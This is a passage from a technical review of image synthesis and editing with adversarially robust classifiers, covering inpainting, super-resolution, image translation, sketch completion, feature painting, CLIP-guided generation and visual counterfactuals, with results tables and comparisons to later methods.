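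It is a little strict to call the good ones failures, since the remaining pixels may not determine what the ear looked like. The bad failures are more informative. The objective doesn't reward a smooth join at the edge of the patch or matching light, except where these affect the class. If the patch covered only lawn, the objective would still favour adding more dog over restoring the grass. This may account for some of the bad failures, but the paper doesn't report how often either kind occurs and gives no numerical score for inpainting. Reviewer 1 asked about pictures with several holes. The formula allows any mask, but the published experiments use a single square.

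### Enlarging small images

Super-resolution is the task of producing a large picture from a small one. Here Santurkar and colleagues use a limit in place of a penalty:

$$\hat{x}_H = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - \uparrow(x_L) \rVert < \varepsilon} \; L(x', y)$$

The small picture is $x_L$, and the arrow enlarges it by turning each pixel into a square block of one colour. PGD starts from this blocky picture and raises the probability of the class while staying within ε of it. Reviewer 2 asked why filling in regions used a penalty and enlarging used a limit, and the published paper doesn't explain. The constraint is simpler for enlarging, because every pixel in the enlarged picture is a rough guess and there is no undamaged region to protect.

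They enlarged 32 × 32 photographs from CIFAR-10 sevenfold, to 224 × 224. In a second experiment, they shrank Restricted ImageNet photographs eightfold, to 28 × 28, and then enlarged them. The settings for both experiments have the same swapped columns, so the table below gives them in the corrected order.

| Task | Synthesis budget | Grey levels per value, if spread evenly | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
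| Inpainting, Restricted ImageNet | 21 | 14 | 720 of size 0.1 |
| Sevenfold enlargement, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 10 | 50 of size 1 |
| Eightfold enlargement, Restricted ImageNet | 8 | 5 | 40 of size 1 |

The eightfold enlargement is closer to the training conditions than generation or inpainting is. Its budget is a little over twice the stated training budget of 3.5, while generation on the same dataset uses 11 times the training budget.

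### Measuring the result

CIFAR-10 has no large originals, so there one can only look at the pictures. For Restricted ImageNet the originals exist, and Santurkar and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *SRGAN-CKAN* (2026), a recent paper on super-resolution, defines as

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the restored picture and the original. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher values are better. Each 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in squared error.

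The robust classifier scored 21.53 dB over the test set. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through neighbouring pixels and uses neither training data nor a label, scored 21.30. The 95% confidence intervals are 21.49 to 21.58 and 21.25 to 21.35, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the gap is small. A gain of 0.23 dB multiplies the squared error by

$$10^{-0.023} \approx 0.95$$

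which is about 5% less. The typical error per value falls from 22.0 grey levels to 21.4.

The search's ℓ2 budget of 8 explains part of this. For a 224 × 224 image, a PSNR of 21.53 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 32.5 between the result and the original. The result is at most 8 from the starting point, so the starting point must have been at least 24.5 from the original, three times the budget. PGD could not have recovered the original even if the class gradient had pointed straight at it. A larger budget would put the original within reach, along with many other images that score higher for the class.

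*SRGAN-CKAN* notes that PSNR also tracks perceived quality poorly and often favours overly smooth pictures. For example, a pixel beside an edge might be equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A grey guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a sharp guess of 0 or 1 averages 0.5 because it is wrong half the time. Across many such pixels, guessing sharply lowers PSNR by 3 dB, even though the grey guess is never right. Invented detail usually lowers PSNR for this reason. Santurkar and colleagues describe their pictures as substantially sharper than the bicubic ones, and if a picture is sharper without a lower PSNR, that is modest evidence that some of the added detail is in the right place.

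### Blocks and sharp faces

The enlarged pictures are blocky. In the eightfold case, the starting image consists of 8 × 8 squares with hard edges between them. PGD removes an edge only if doing so raises the probability of the class, and a budget equivalent to five grey levels per value is too small to smooth away every edge. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the blockiness to the crude starting image and expect that starting from a bicubic enlargement would give better results.

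Reviewer 3 asked what would happen if enlargement were treated as inpainting, a more common approach in super-resolution research. If shrinking a picture means keeping every eighth pixel in each direction, one pixel in 64 is known and the mask covers the rest. The blocks would then have no special role, because only the known pixels would constrain the picture.

The added detail is also uneven. The pictures are sharpest in regions that matter for the class, such as an animal's face, because the class gradient is large there and each PGD step changes pixels in proportion to the gradient. An ℓ2 budget allows larger changes when fewer values change. If PGD uses its whole budget of 8 on a tenth of the values, each can move by 17 grey levels, compared with 5 if the change were spread evenly over all of them, while the lawn behind the dog stays blocky.

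### What a class score leaves out

A short calculation shows what is missing from both objectives. Write d for the pixels one has actually measured, whether the undamaged part of a photograph or a small copy of it. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that d depends on the class only through the picture, the probability of a full picture x given d and the class y satisfies

$$\log p(x \,|\, d, y) = \log p(d \,|\, x) + \log p(y \,|\, x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

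The first term on the right scores how well x agrees with the measurements. The second, which the classifier supplies, scores how much x looks like its class. The third, called the prior, scores how probable x is as a picture. Santurkar and colleagues' inpainting objective has versions of the first two terms but no prior.

The class term can't replace p(x). A classifier may give "dog" a probability of 99.9% both for a dog on smooth grass and for the same dog on grass made of 8 × 8 squares. The class term then has the same value for both pictures, although only the first looks like a photograph. A robust classifier's scores may still carry some information about p(x), an idea that later work on energy functions takes up, but adversarial training doesn't directly train them to do so.

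For super-resolution, the first term is also weak. A strict version would require the enlarged image to reproduce the small one when shrunk again, but the limit ε only keeps the result near one particular enlargement. Within that limit, PGD can add fine texture that averages out and so remains consistent with the small image, but it can also darken a whole 8 × 8 block by a few grey levels, which contradicts the measured pixel.

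### Methods made for restoration

Reviewer 3 of Santurkar and colleagues' paper objected that it neither discussed nor compared its results with three other optimisation methods: Deep Image Prior, plug-and-play methods and regularisation by denoising. All three supply the missing prior, and none needs a label. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer repeated the point, asking how the inpainting compares with the latter two. The published version cites only Deep Image Prior and compares its results with none of the three.

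*Deep Image Prior* (2017) uses an untrained neural network. The method adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the known pixels of a damaged picture or, when shrunk, matches a small picture. Networks of this type produce natural-looking structure more readily than noise, so stopping early enough gives a repaired picture. In one example, the output after 2,400 rounds showed most of the image without its halos and blockiness, but by 50,000 rounds it had reproduced those too. The method uses no data beyond the given picture, so according to the paper it can be fairly compared with bicubic interpolation. It would have been an obvious addition to the comparison at 21.30 dB.

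Plug-and-play methods take their prior from a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from pictures of every kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior*, alternate between two operations:

$$x_k = \arg\min_x \lVert d - A(x) \rVert^2 + \alpha_k \lVert x - z_{k-1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_k = \mathrm{Denoise}(x_k)$$

A stands for the damage, such as shrinking or blurring. The first operation finds a picture that fits the measurements while staying near the last denoised version. The second removes whatever looks like noise. A good denoiser would treat leftover block edges as noise, on both the lawn and the dog. Zhang and colleagues report results that equal or beat those of networks trained specifically for deblurring, super-resolution or reconstructing colour from camera sensor data. Regularisation by denoising also uses a denoiser, but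 it adds a penalty that depends on how much the denoiser would change the picture.

Santurkar and colleagues write that they kept their toolkit minimal to show its potential, and did not aim to match the best methods. That is a reasonable defence of a modest score, but it leaves open how much the robust classifier contributes, because the only method they compared scores with is a formula that ignores the picture's content.

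### A later comparison with robust features

No later paper seems to have compared the 2019 inpainting or super-resolution method with these rivals. The closest is a study of denoising by Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*. They took a standard and a robust version of AlexNet, a small early classifier, and trained a second network, a decoder, for each version to turn its internal features back into a picture. They then added heavy noise to photographs and measured how well each classifier and decoder pair removed it. The table gives PSNR in dB on three sets of photographs, with two established denoisers, MLP and TNRD, for comparison.

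| Photographs | Standard features | Robust features | MLP | TNRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBSD68 | 22.63 | 25.26 | 25.18 | 24.75 |
| Kodak24 | 23.19 | 25.49 | 26.31 | 25.99 |
| McMaster | 23.15 | 25.35 | 26.04 | 25.01 |

Robust features beat standard ones by 2.2 to 2.6 dB, or 40% to 45% less squared error. Only the classifier's training differed, which is the kind of control Reviewer 3 had asked for. The robust version narrowly beats the dedicated denoisers on CBSD68, the largest set, but trails one of them, MLP, by about 0.8 and 0.7 dB on the other two.

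This result is weaker evidence for the 2019 method than it looks, because it relies on a decoder. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained the decoder on ImageNet photographs, so it has learned what pictures look like and can supply the missing prior. The decoder also receives fine detail from the classifier's early layers through extra connections, and it uses no class score.

Another of their experiments is closer to Santurkar and colleagues' procedure because it includes a direct search over pixels. It tested how well a photograph could be rebuilt from the robust AlexNet's features alone. Using gradient steps to search for pixels that reproduce the features gave 16.7 dB, and a trained decoder gave 17.2 dB. On SSIM, which measures agreement in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, the decoder scored 0.36 and the search 0.18. With standard features, the decoder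 reached only 15.1 dB. Robust features therefore seem to hold more usable information about the picture, and the trained decoder seems to extract it better than the pixel search does.

### Restoration with diffusion models

Much of the restoration research of 2025 and 2026 builds on diffusion models. A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at every level of noise, from barely visible to total. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. To restore a picture, one steers each stage towards the measurements:

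$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \,|\, d) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(d \,|\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised picture. The denoiser supplies the first term on the right, which is the prior that the class score lacks. The second term pulls the picture towards agreement with d. A simple version for inpainting overwrites the known region after each stage with the measured pixels plus the right amount of noise, and the model fills in the hole to match. The same trained model works for any kind of damage that a formula can describe.

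*Measurement-Aligned Sampling for Inverse Problem* (2025) is an example of how broad the tests have become. It covers super-resolution, deblurring, colourisation, inpainting with both boxes and irregular holes, severe JPEG compression, and pictures reduced to two bits per value. It compares its method with five earlier diffusion-based ones on 100 test images from ImageNet and 100 from a set of faces. Zheng (2026), in *Outlier Robust Diffusion Solvers*, gives settings for fourfold enlargement, three kinds of deblurring, and pictures with 70% of their pixels missing at random. ("Robust" here refers to bad measurements, not adversarial training.) Filling in 70% of pixels missing at random can be easier than filling in a square hole that covers 7% of the picture, because nearly every randomly missing pixel has a known neighbour, while the middle of a 60 × 60 hole is 30 pixels from the nearest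 known pixel.

Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) show in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* that energy-based models, which assign low values to probable images, can also fill in missing regions.

Researchers now rarely rely on PSNR alone. *SRGAN-CKAN* recommends combining it with measures of perceived quality, because training for realism often lowers PSNR. One such measure, LPIPS, compares two pictures by their features inside a pretrained network. *Coloring the Noise* (2026), on super-resolution, also runs other programs on the restored pictures to see whether they can still find objects, outline them and read text on roads. This is a sensible test for a method that receives only pixels, but it would overrate a robust classifier that had been given the label, since PGD would have optimised the picture entirely to make the object easier to recognise.

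## Changing an object's class, completing sketches and painting features

The same search can start from an intact photograph or a drawing. Santurkar and colleagues used it to turn one kind of object into another, finish crude sketches, and paint single features, such as grass, onto chosen parts of a picture.

### Horses into zebras

Image-to-image translation means changing a picture from one category to another while keeping the rest of it the same. A network can learn the conversion directly from paired examples, such as photographs of the same valley in summer and winter. Some conversions, such as horse to zebra, have no real pairs to photograph, so researchers often use unpaired sets, such as a collection of horse photographs and a separate collection of zebra photographs. Santurkar and colleagues used unpaired sets of horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter scenes.

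For each collection they trained a robust ResNet-50 only to tell the two sets apart. To edit a horse photograph, they used it as the seed image and ran PGD towards "zebra". With just two classes, the gradient formula for generation reduces to a single term:

$$-\nabla_x L = P_{\text{horse}}\left(\nabla_x S_{\text{zebra}} - \nabla_x S_{\text{horse}}\right)$$

PGD rescales every step to a fixed length, so the factor in front has no effect and each step follows the difference between the two score gradients. Anything that would raise both scores equally, such as a clearer leg, cancels out. This leaves only what the classifier uses to tell horses from zebras, which is why it can edit images without being trained on before-and-after pairs.

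The training budget was 5, with seven attack steps of size 0.9. For editing, the synthesis budget was 60, with 80 steps of size 0.5. Those steps cover a distance of at most 40, so the number of steps limits the result, not the budget. That distance is eight times the training budget and equals the synthesis budget for generating ImageNet pictures. The objective has no penalty for altering the grass or the fence. They survive because the steps run out and because the gradient is small wherever a change would not help to separate the classes.

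Santurkar and colleagues report that the edits mostly change colour, texture and stripes. The three collections suit such edits well, since horses and zebras have similar outlines, as do apples and oranges. None of the three tasks tests a change of outline, such as turning a horse into a giraffe. The researchers also edited photographs with their full ImageNet classifier, targeting its "zebra" and "orange" classes with 80 steps of size 1. The evidence is all pictures, many of them randomly selected. The paper gives no score for translation and no side-by-side comparison with a GAN. Reviewer 1 complained about noise in both the translations and the generated images.

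### The classifier that learned blue sky

All the classifiers above were trained with ℓ2 budgets. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse and zebra classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, PGD from a zebra photograph towards "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. The classifier appeared to have associated "horse" with blue sky, so PGD changed the background instead of the animal.

Presumably blue sky was more common in the horse photographs than in the zebra ones. A classifier can lower its training loss by using any difference between the two sets, and the labels don't specify that only the animal matters. Adversarial training stops the classifier from relying only on differences that a small change can erase. Suppose a third of a typical horse photograph is sky with a blue value of 0.8, and the same region of a zebra photograph is dry grassland with a blue value of 0.4. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.02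 can bring these values no closer than 0.78 and 0.42, which are still easy to tell apart. In ℓ2, making the sky match the grassland takes a change of about 52 (0.4 times the square root of 16,700 pixels), ten times the training budget of 5. Sky colour, like stripes, is therefore a robust feature under either norm.

This limits what one can conclude from a convincing edit. Robustness makes it likely that the features a classifier uses are visible, but they need not belong to the object the class is named after. One can see this problem in the edited picture, but not in the classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs from the same collection, because the sky is just as informative there. Researchers have since made edits specifically to explain classifiers' decisions.

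Theory only partly explains why the ℓ∞ classifier failed and the ℓ2 one did not. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analysed linear regression on data with "core" features, which belong to the object, and "spurious" ones, which tend to accompany it. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget increased reliance on the spurious features. With an ℓ∞ budget, this happened only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. A broad blue sky might meet that condition, which would fit the failure. But the ℓ2 result predicts that the ℓ2 classifier would also rely more on spurious features, and its translations between horses and zebras were still meaningful. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial and distributional robustness do not always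 conflict, and that whether they do depends heavily on how separable the features are, which nobody has measured for the horse and zebra photographs.

Santurkar and colleagues blame the simplicity of the task when the model transforms the background instead of the object, and they recommend richer datasets. Their argument is sound, within limits. A classifier can use blue sky to separate most horses from most zebras in a small collection, but not to identify a horse among 1,000 classes that include aircraft, kites and church towers. They add that GANs trained for translation sometimes make the same mistake.

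### From a sketch to a picture

To turn a sketch into an image, a person draws an animal, chooses a class, and runs PGD from the drawing towards that class. The classifier does not have to recognise the drawing, because the person supplies the label. A graduate student with no training in art drew the published sketches, and *Robustness Beyond Security*, the team's blog post about the paper, calls its example "very crude".

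The sketch replaces the random seed used for generation and, unlike the seed, supplies a pose, an outline and a definite number of legs. The classifier adds surface detail typical of the class. According to Santurkar and colleagues, the results look realistic and keep the sketch's key characteristics.

The paper lists no budget or number of steps for sketches, but its translation settings suggest why the outline survives. They use 80 steps of size 0.5, which can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 40. A black line 600 pixels long and 3 pixels wide covers 1,800 pixels, and turning it white means changing 5,400 values from 0 to 1, a distance of 73. PGD could therefore not erase the line even if every step went towards doing so. Blank paper would stay pale for the same reason, since darkening a whole white page to mid-grey takes a distance of 194. A sketch with a coloured background,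 or a much larger budget, would avoid pale results.

PGD also keeps the artist's mistakes. If a leg is in the wrong place, PGD will cover it in fur, but will move it only if that raises the probability of the target class.

Reviewer 3, who criticized much of the paper, called the sketch conversion clever, but it is the paper's least tested application. The evidence is a handful of pictures, with no score, no test of whether people can match a result to its sketch, and no comparison with the GANs that already turned sketches into images. The translation and inpainting examples were at least drawn at random from a test set, but no such set existed for the sketches.

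### Single components of the representation

A class score is a blunt tool for editing. Raising "zebra" may add stripes, a mane and savannah all at once. For finer control one can look one step back in the network, at the representation layer, the last layer before the class scores. In a ResNet-50 it describes a picture by 2,048 numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of them:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{f=1}^{2048} w_{c,f}\, R(x)_f + b_c$$

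R(x) is the list of 2,048 components, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The gradient of a class score is therefore a weighted sum of 2,048 component gradients, and an editor can follow a single component's gradient instead.

This is useful only if a single component corresponds to something visible. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by maximising one component at a time:

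$$x' = \arg\max_{x'} R(x')_f$$

PGD took 200 steps of size 1, starting from random photographs or from noise. The limit of 1,000 on the total change had no effect, because two 224 × 224 pictures can differ by at most 388. With a robust classifier, increasing a given component produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most strongly, so it was not just a product of the search. With a standard classifier, PGD increased the component just as easily, but the resulting images tended to look meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. Adding random shifts and rotations during the search made these images more attractive but did not make the components recognisable.

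A second experiment shows that the components together also capture visible content. Engstrom and colleagues took two photographs, a source and a target, and changed the source until its representation matched the target's. With a standard classifier, the source could reach nearly the same 2,048 numbers as the target while looking almost unchanged. With a robust one, it came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class that the network had never seen. When they limited how far the image could move from the source, the robust representation got close to the target's only if the limit was far above the training budget of 3.

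This provides another way to edit, since one can aim for a mixture of two representations:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_{x} \left\lVert \lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2) - R(x) \right\rVert_2$$

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes from the second photograph into the first. Matching the averaged representations takes up to 10,000 gradient steps per picture, but it avoids the two overlapping, transparent animals that averaging the pixels would produce.

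Engstrom and colleagues added a single feature, "stripes" or "red limbs", to random photographs by increasing that feature's component until it was larger than all the others. They call this stopping rule a heuristic. It is rough because components can have different typical sizes, so one that is normally small needs a much larger edit to exceed the others than one that is often among the largest.

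### Painting inside a mask

Early stopping limits how much of the picture changes but not where. Santurkar and colleagues added a mask:

$$x_I = \arg\max_{x'} \; R(x')_f - \lambda_P \lVert (x-x') \odot (1-m) \rVert$$

This is the inpainting objective with a component in place of the class, and the mask m marks the region the user wants to paint. The first term depends on the whole picture, but the method can still paint a small corner because each component of a ResNet-50's representation is the average of a feature detector's responses over a 7 × 7 grid of positions. Grass in any part of the grid therefore raises the "grass" component. The published example builds a scene in stages, adding one feature to one region and starting the next edit from the result.

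A person decides what each component means and supplies the masks, two points that Reviewer 2 asked about in the NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Santurkar and colleagues. To name a component, the person maximises it starting from noise and looks at the result, then checks the photographs that activate it most, as Engstrom and colleagues did. *Robustness Beyond Security* describes the painting tool as having a "human in the loop" who picks the region and the feature. The tool was modelled on GANpaint, which, according to MIT News, lets users change the size of objects in an uploaded photograph or add new ones such as trees and buildings. GANpaint manipulates the internal units of a network trained to generate images, while the 2019 tool uses only a classifier.

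The name given to a component is an interpretation based on a few pictures. A component called "stripes" may also respond to fences or ploughed fields, so painting with it could produce either. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) reports two studies that went beyond the researchers' own judgement: a large crowdsourced study of whether people can interpret such components, and a user study with engineers who used them to debug classifiers.

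Later methods work without a robust network. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024) edit a photograph to strengthen the response of one component of any pretrained classifier, for example one that responds to knots, without a generator or adversarial training. *VITAL* (2025) visualises the components of an ordinary ResNet-50 by making the synthetic picture's internal statistics match those of 50 real photographs, while shifting the picture slightly at every step. The 2019 toolkit omitted such aids by design.

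### Moving and reshaping objects

Painting adds a texture to a region but cannot move a bird to the other side of the frame. Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *MAGIC*, combined a slightly robust classifier with several other components to do this from a single photograph. The user supplies a mask that marks the object in the original and a second mask with the shape and position that the object should have. The search starts from random noise and minimises

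$$L(x', c) + \eta\,\rho_{\text{patch}}(x', x) + \gamma\,\rho_{\text{mask}}(x', m') + \kappa\,\rho_{\text{smooth}}(x') + \nu\,\rho_{\text{stats}}(x', x)$$

Here x is the original photograph, c is the class that the classifier assigns to it, and m′ is the new mask. The terms do the following:

- The classification loss L keeps the object recognisable.
- The patch term comes from a small second network that learns, during the search, to tell patches of the new picture from patches of the original. Lowering this term makes the local textures match.
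- The mask term comes from a third network, which learned beforehand to outline the object in the original photograph. That network is then frozen, and the search changes the picture until the outline it computes agrees with m′.
- The last two terms penalise roughness and extreme values, and keep the average responses inside the classifier close to those for the original.

The classifier's training budget was 0.05, a sixtieth of the 3 that Santurkar and colleagues used on ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image, it would change each value by 0.03 grey levels. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues call such a classifier quasi-robust, since it would not withstand a serious attack. One reason for the small budget is accuracy, because the method relies on the classifier to name the class. The robust ImageNet classifier of Engstrom and colleagues labels 57.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.1%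 for a standard one.

The other reason is detail. With a standard classifier, a simpler version of the method produced objects broken into fragments. A slightly robust classifier joined the pieces, but a highly robust one made the objects blurry. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues attribute the blur to strongly robust networks relying on coarse edges. One would expect this from adversarial training, because a small perturbation can erase a faint, thin edge more easily than a bold outline. The result also qualifies the finding by Santurkar and colleagues that the training budget hardly matters. They compared two budgets on CIFAR-10, while these pictures span budgets from zero to about 5 on much larger images.

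Rouhsedaghat and colleagues also measured how much each component contributed by starting from IMAGINE, an earlier method with a standard classifier, and making their changes one at a time. Their main comparison was with DeepSIM, a GAN trained on a single picture and its mask.

| Method | FID, objects | FID, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE (standard classifier) | 75.90 | 79.14 |
| With the quasi-robust classifier | 60.99 | 82.11 |
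| With a larger patch network as well | 58.36 | 51.86 |
| Full MAGIC, including the mask term | 30.79 | 41.36 |
| DeepSIM | 72.71 | 136.87 |

Only the classifier changes between the first two rows, so they isolate the effect of robustness. FID fell by a fifth for pictures of objects and rose slightly for scenes. This makes sense if the classifier helps by keeping an object coherent, since a landscape has no single central object. Most of the remaining improvement came from the mask term for pictures of objects and from the patch network for scenes. The robust classifier therefore helps, but MAGIC depends much more on other components than the 2019 toolkit does.

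In a survey, 120 people preferred MAGIC's pictures to DeepSIM's in 55% of comparisons for objects and 87% for scenes, although Rouhsedaghat and colleagues had left out DeepSIM's worst failures. MAGIC can't remove an object or change its size drastically, because the last term keeps the new picture's statistics close to the original's. Pale traces of the original object sometimes remain.

### Replacing the class with a sentence

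All these edits depend on the fixed list of classes or components that a classifier happens to have. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, removes that limit. One half of it, the image encoder f, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other half, the text encoder g, does the same for a sentence. Their cosine similarity measures how well the two match:

$$s(x, t) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(t) \rVert}$$

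Gradient ascent on s should move a picture towards any description, but ordinary CLIP has the usual problem of standard networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that pictures CLIP matches to "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise.

In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to make it robust, keeping the text encoder frozen. In each round, they used five PGD steps to alter the pictures so that they became less similar to their captions, then updated the image encoder's weights to raise the similarity again. The alterations were limited to a budget of 1.5, or about one grey level per pixel value. They kept the budget small because they wanted better gradients rather than security, and feared that a larger budget would make the network forget what it had learned from its 400 million image-caption pairs.

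To generate a picture from a sentence, they first fitted a Gaussian to each of 200 classes of 16 × 16 photographs, much as Santurkar and colleagues had done for their seeds. They drew many blurry candidates, enlarged them to 224 × 224 and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the sentence. They then took 1,000 gradient steps on the pixels. At each step they made several copies of the picture, cropped and distorted each at random, and followed the gradient of the similarity for all the copies together, so that a change that raises the similarity for only one exact arrangement of pixels has little effect.

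Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 pictures from captions of everyday photographs in the MS-COCO collection and compared the pictures' scores with published ones for five text-to-image generators. CLIPScore is the similarity between a picture and its caption according to a CLIP model.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | IS | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-GAN | – | 8.5 | 74.1 | – |
| AttnGAN | 230 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
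| CogView | 4,000 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| DALL-E | 12,000 | 17.9 | 27.5 | – |
| GLIDE | 6,000 | – | 12.2 | – |
| CLIPAG | 150 | 18.7 | 42.3 | 34.7 |

CLIPAG scores well for matching the prompt but has a worse FID than every generator in the table except Stack-GAN, which repeats the pattern of 2019. The high CLIPScore is weak evidence of quality, since the search maximises similarity in one CLIP model and the score measures it in another. Ganz and Elad suggest that the FID is poor because CLIPAG favours colourful, cartoonish pictures, and they acknowledge that the results do not rival the best generators of the time.

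Some failures resemble the blue sky example. For a caption about a "vibrant fiesta", the search produced an attempt at the word "fiesta" in the picture, and for another caption it produced the words "town" and "tower". Photographs that contain a written word often have captions that repeat it, so writing the word effectively raises the similarity between picture and caption. Adversarial training does not discourage this, because large letters are as robust a feature as a mermaid or a street musician.

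CLIPAG can also restyle an existing photograph to match a description. An earlier tool, CLIPStyler, trains a small extra network for each photograph because CLIP's gradients are too poor to use directly. Without that network, CLIP failed completely and CLIPAG gave much better results, though the evidence is again a set of pictures.

Ganz and Elad tested CLIPAG with CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts curves until the drawing matches a text. They made drawings for 100 prompts and had a separate, larger CLIP model pick the right prompt for each one. Without random crops and distortions, it picked correctly for 1% of the drawings made with ordinary CLIP, which is no better than chance, and for 32% of those made with CLIPAG. With the crops and distortions, the figures were 70% and 72%, though a second judging model still found a clear gap, 31% against 52%. Random distortion thus provides much of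 the benefit of robust fine-tuning, and the size of the remaining benefit depends on the judging model.

CLIPAG's own generator also relies on such distortions. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) concludes from this that CLIPAG's gradients are not informative enough to produce a realistic picture from a single view, and describes its images as good-looking but often unrealistic. Other researchers keep the robust classifier but leave most of the drawing to a generator. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026), for example, uses adversarial training to get classifier gradients that can steer a picture towards a chosen class.

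## Small edits that show what would change a classifier's decision

A visual counterfactual is a small edit of an image that makes a classifier choose a different, specified class. For example, it can show what would have to change in a photograph of a horse for the classifier to call it a zebra. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, made such edits by searching a real photograph of the second class for a region that pushed the classifier towards that class when swapped into the first photograph. People learning to tell bird species apart did better with these explanations than with training examples alone.

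Synthesis needs no second photograph. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual of a photograph x for a target class t as

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \lVert z-x\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} P_t(z)$$

where ε is the synthesis budget. This is essentially the search that turned horses into zebras, and what makes it an explanation is the size of the budget. A large budget lets PGD repaint the whole animal. A small one forces it to spend the change on whatever raises the probability of the target class most, so the edit picks out the features that matter most to the classifier near this particular photograph. The target can also be the class that the classifier has already chosen, in which case the edit shows what would make it more confident.

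With a standard classifier, the search is a targeted attack and returns the usual static. Augustin and colleagues found this, as did Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. The static is in a sense a correct answer, since adding it does change the decision, but nobody can see from it what the network responds to.

### Low confidence around unrelated images

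Readers will take the probability given with a counterfactual as a measure of how far the edit has progressed. This only works if the probability stays low until features of the class appear. Augustin and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training does not ensure this for images that belong to none of the classes. Their CIFAR-10 classifier with a training budget of 0.5 gave its top class an average probability of 56% on such images, whereas an even split over ten classes would give each 10%.

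Their remedy, RATIO, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta, z, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_o} L(\theta, z, u)\Big]$$

The first term is adversarial training as before. For the second, training searches for the small change to an unrelated image that pushes the classifier's probabilities furthest from an even split u, and teaches the classifier to output the even split anyway. The unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million tiny photographs for CIFAR-10, and from the ImageNet classes outside its nine groups for Restricted ImageNet. Training allowed larger changes to unrelated images than to images from the real classes, with a budget of 1 rather than 0.25 or 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

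| CIFAR-10 | Standard | Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | RATIO, budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.0% | 70.4% | 70.5% |
| Mean top probability on unrelated images | 62.0% | 55.8% | 33.9% |
| Real photographs ranked above attacked unrelated images | 1.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

The last row gives the chance that a CIFAR-10 photograph gets a higher top probability than an unrelated image that an attacker has altered to raise its top probability. Random guessing would give 50%.

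For editing, RATIO's second term matters most when the starting picture is unusual. If an edit starts from a photograph of a teapot and stops as soon as "cat" reaches 90%, ordinary adversarial training may let the search stop before anything catlike is clearly visible, while RATIO requires further changes to the image. Around photographs of the ten real classes, the two classifiers behave much alike and produce similar edits, adding pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. For these photographs, the second term improves the classifier's confidence estimates more than the appearance of the edits. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO's edits showed features of the right class, but misplaced features often made the images recognizable as synthetic.

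### How the norm decides which pixels change

An ℓ2 budget has a drawback on large photographs. Boreiko and colleagues found that it spreads changes over the whole frame, including background that has nothing to do with the object. They generalised the distance to

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and compared p = 1, 1.5 and 2. The effect of p follows from their solution for a single step. If $w_i$ is the gradient for pixel value i, the change that raises the score most within the budget satisfies

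$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

as long as no value reaches black or white. With p = 2 the change is proportional to the gradient, and with p = 1.5 to its square. As p approaches 1, almost everything goes to the few values with the steepest gradients until they hit their limits.

Suppose an animal fills a tenth of the picture and the gradient is ten times as large on the animal as in the background. Under ℓ2, 47% of the total change falls on the background because it covers most of the picture, compared with only 8% under ℓ1.5.

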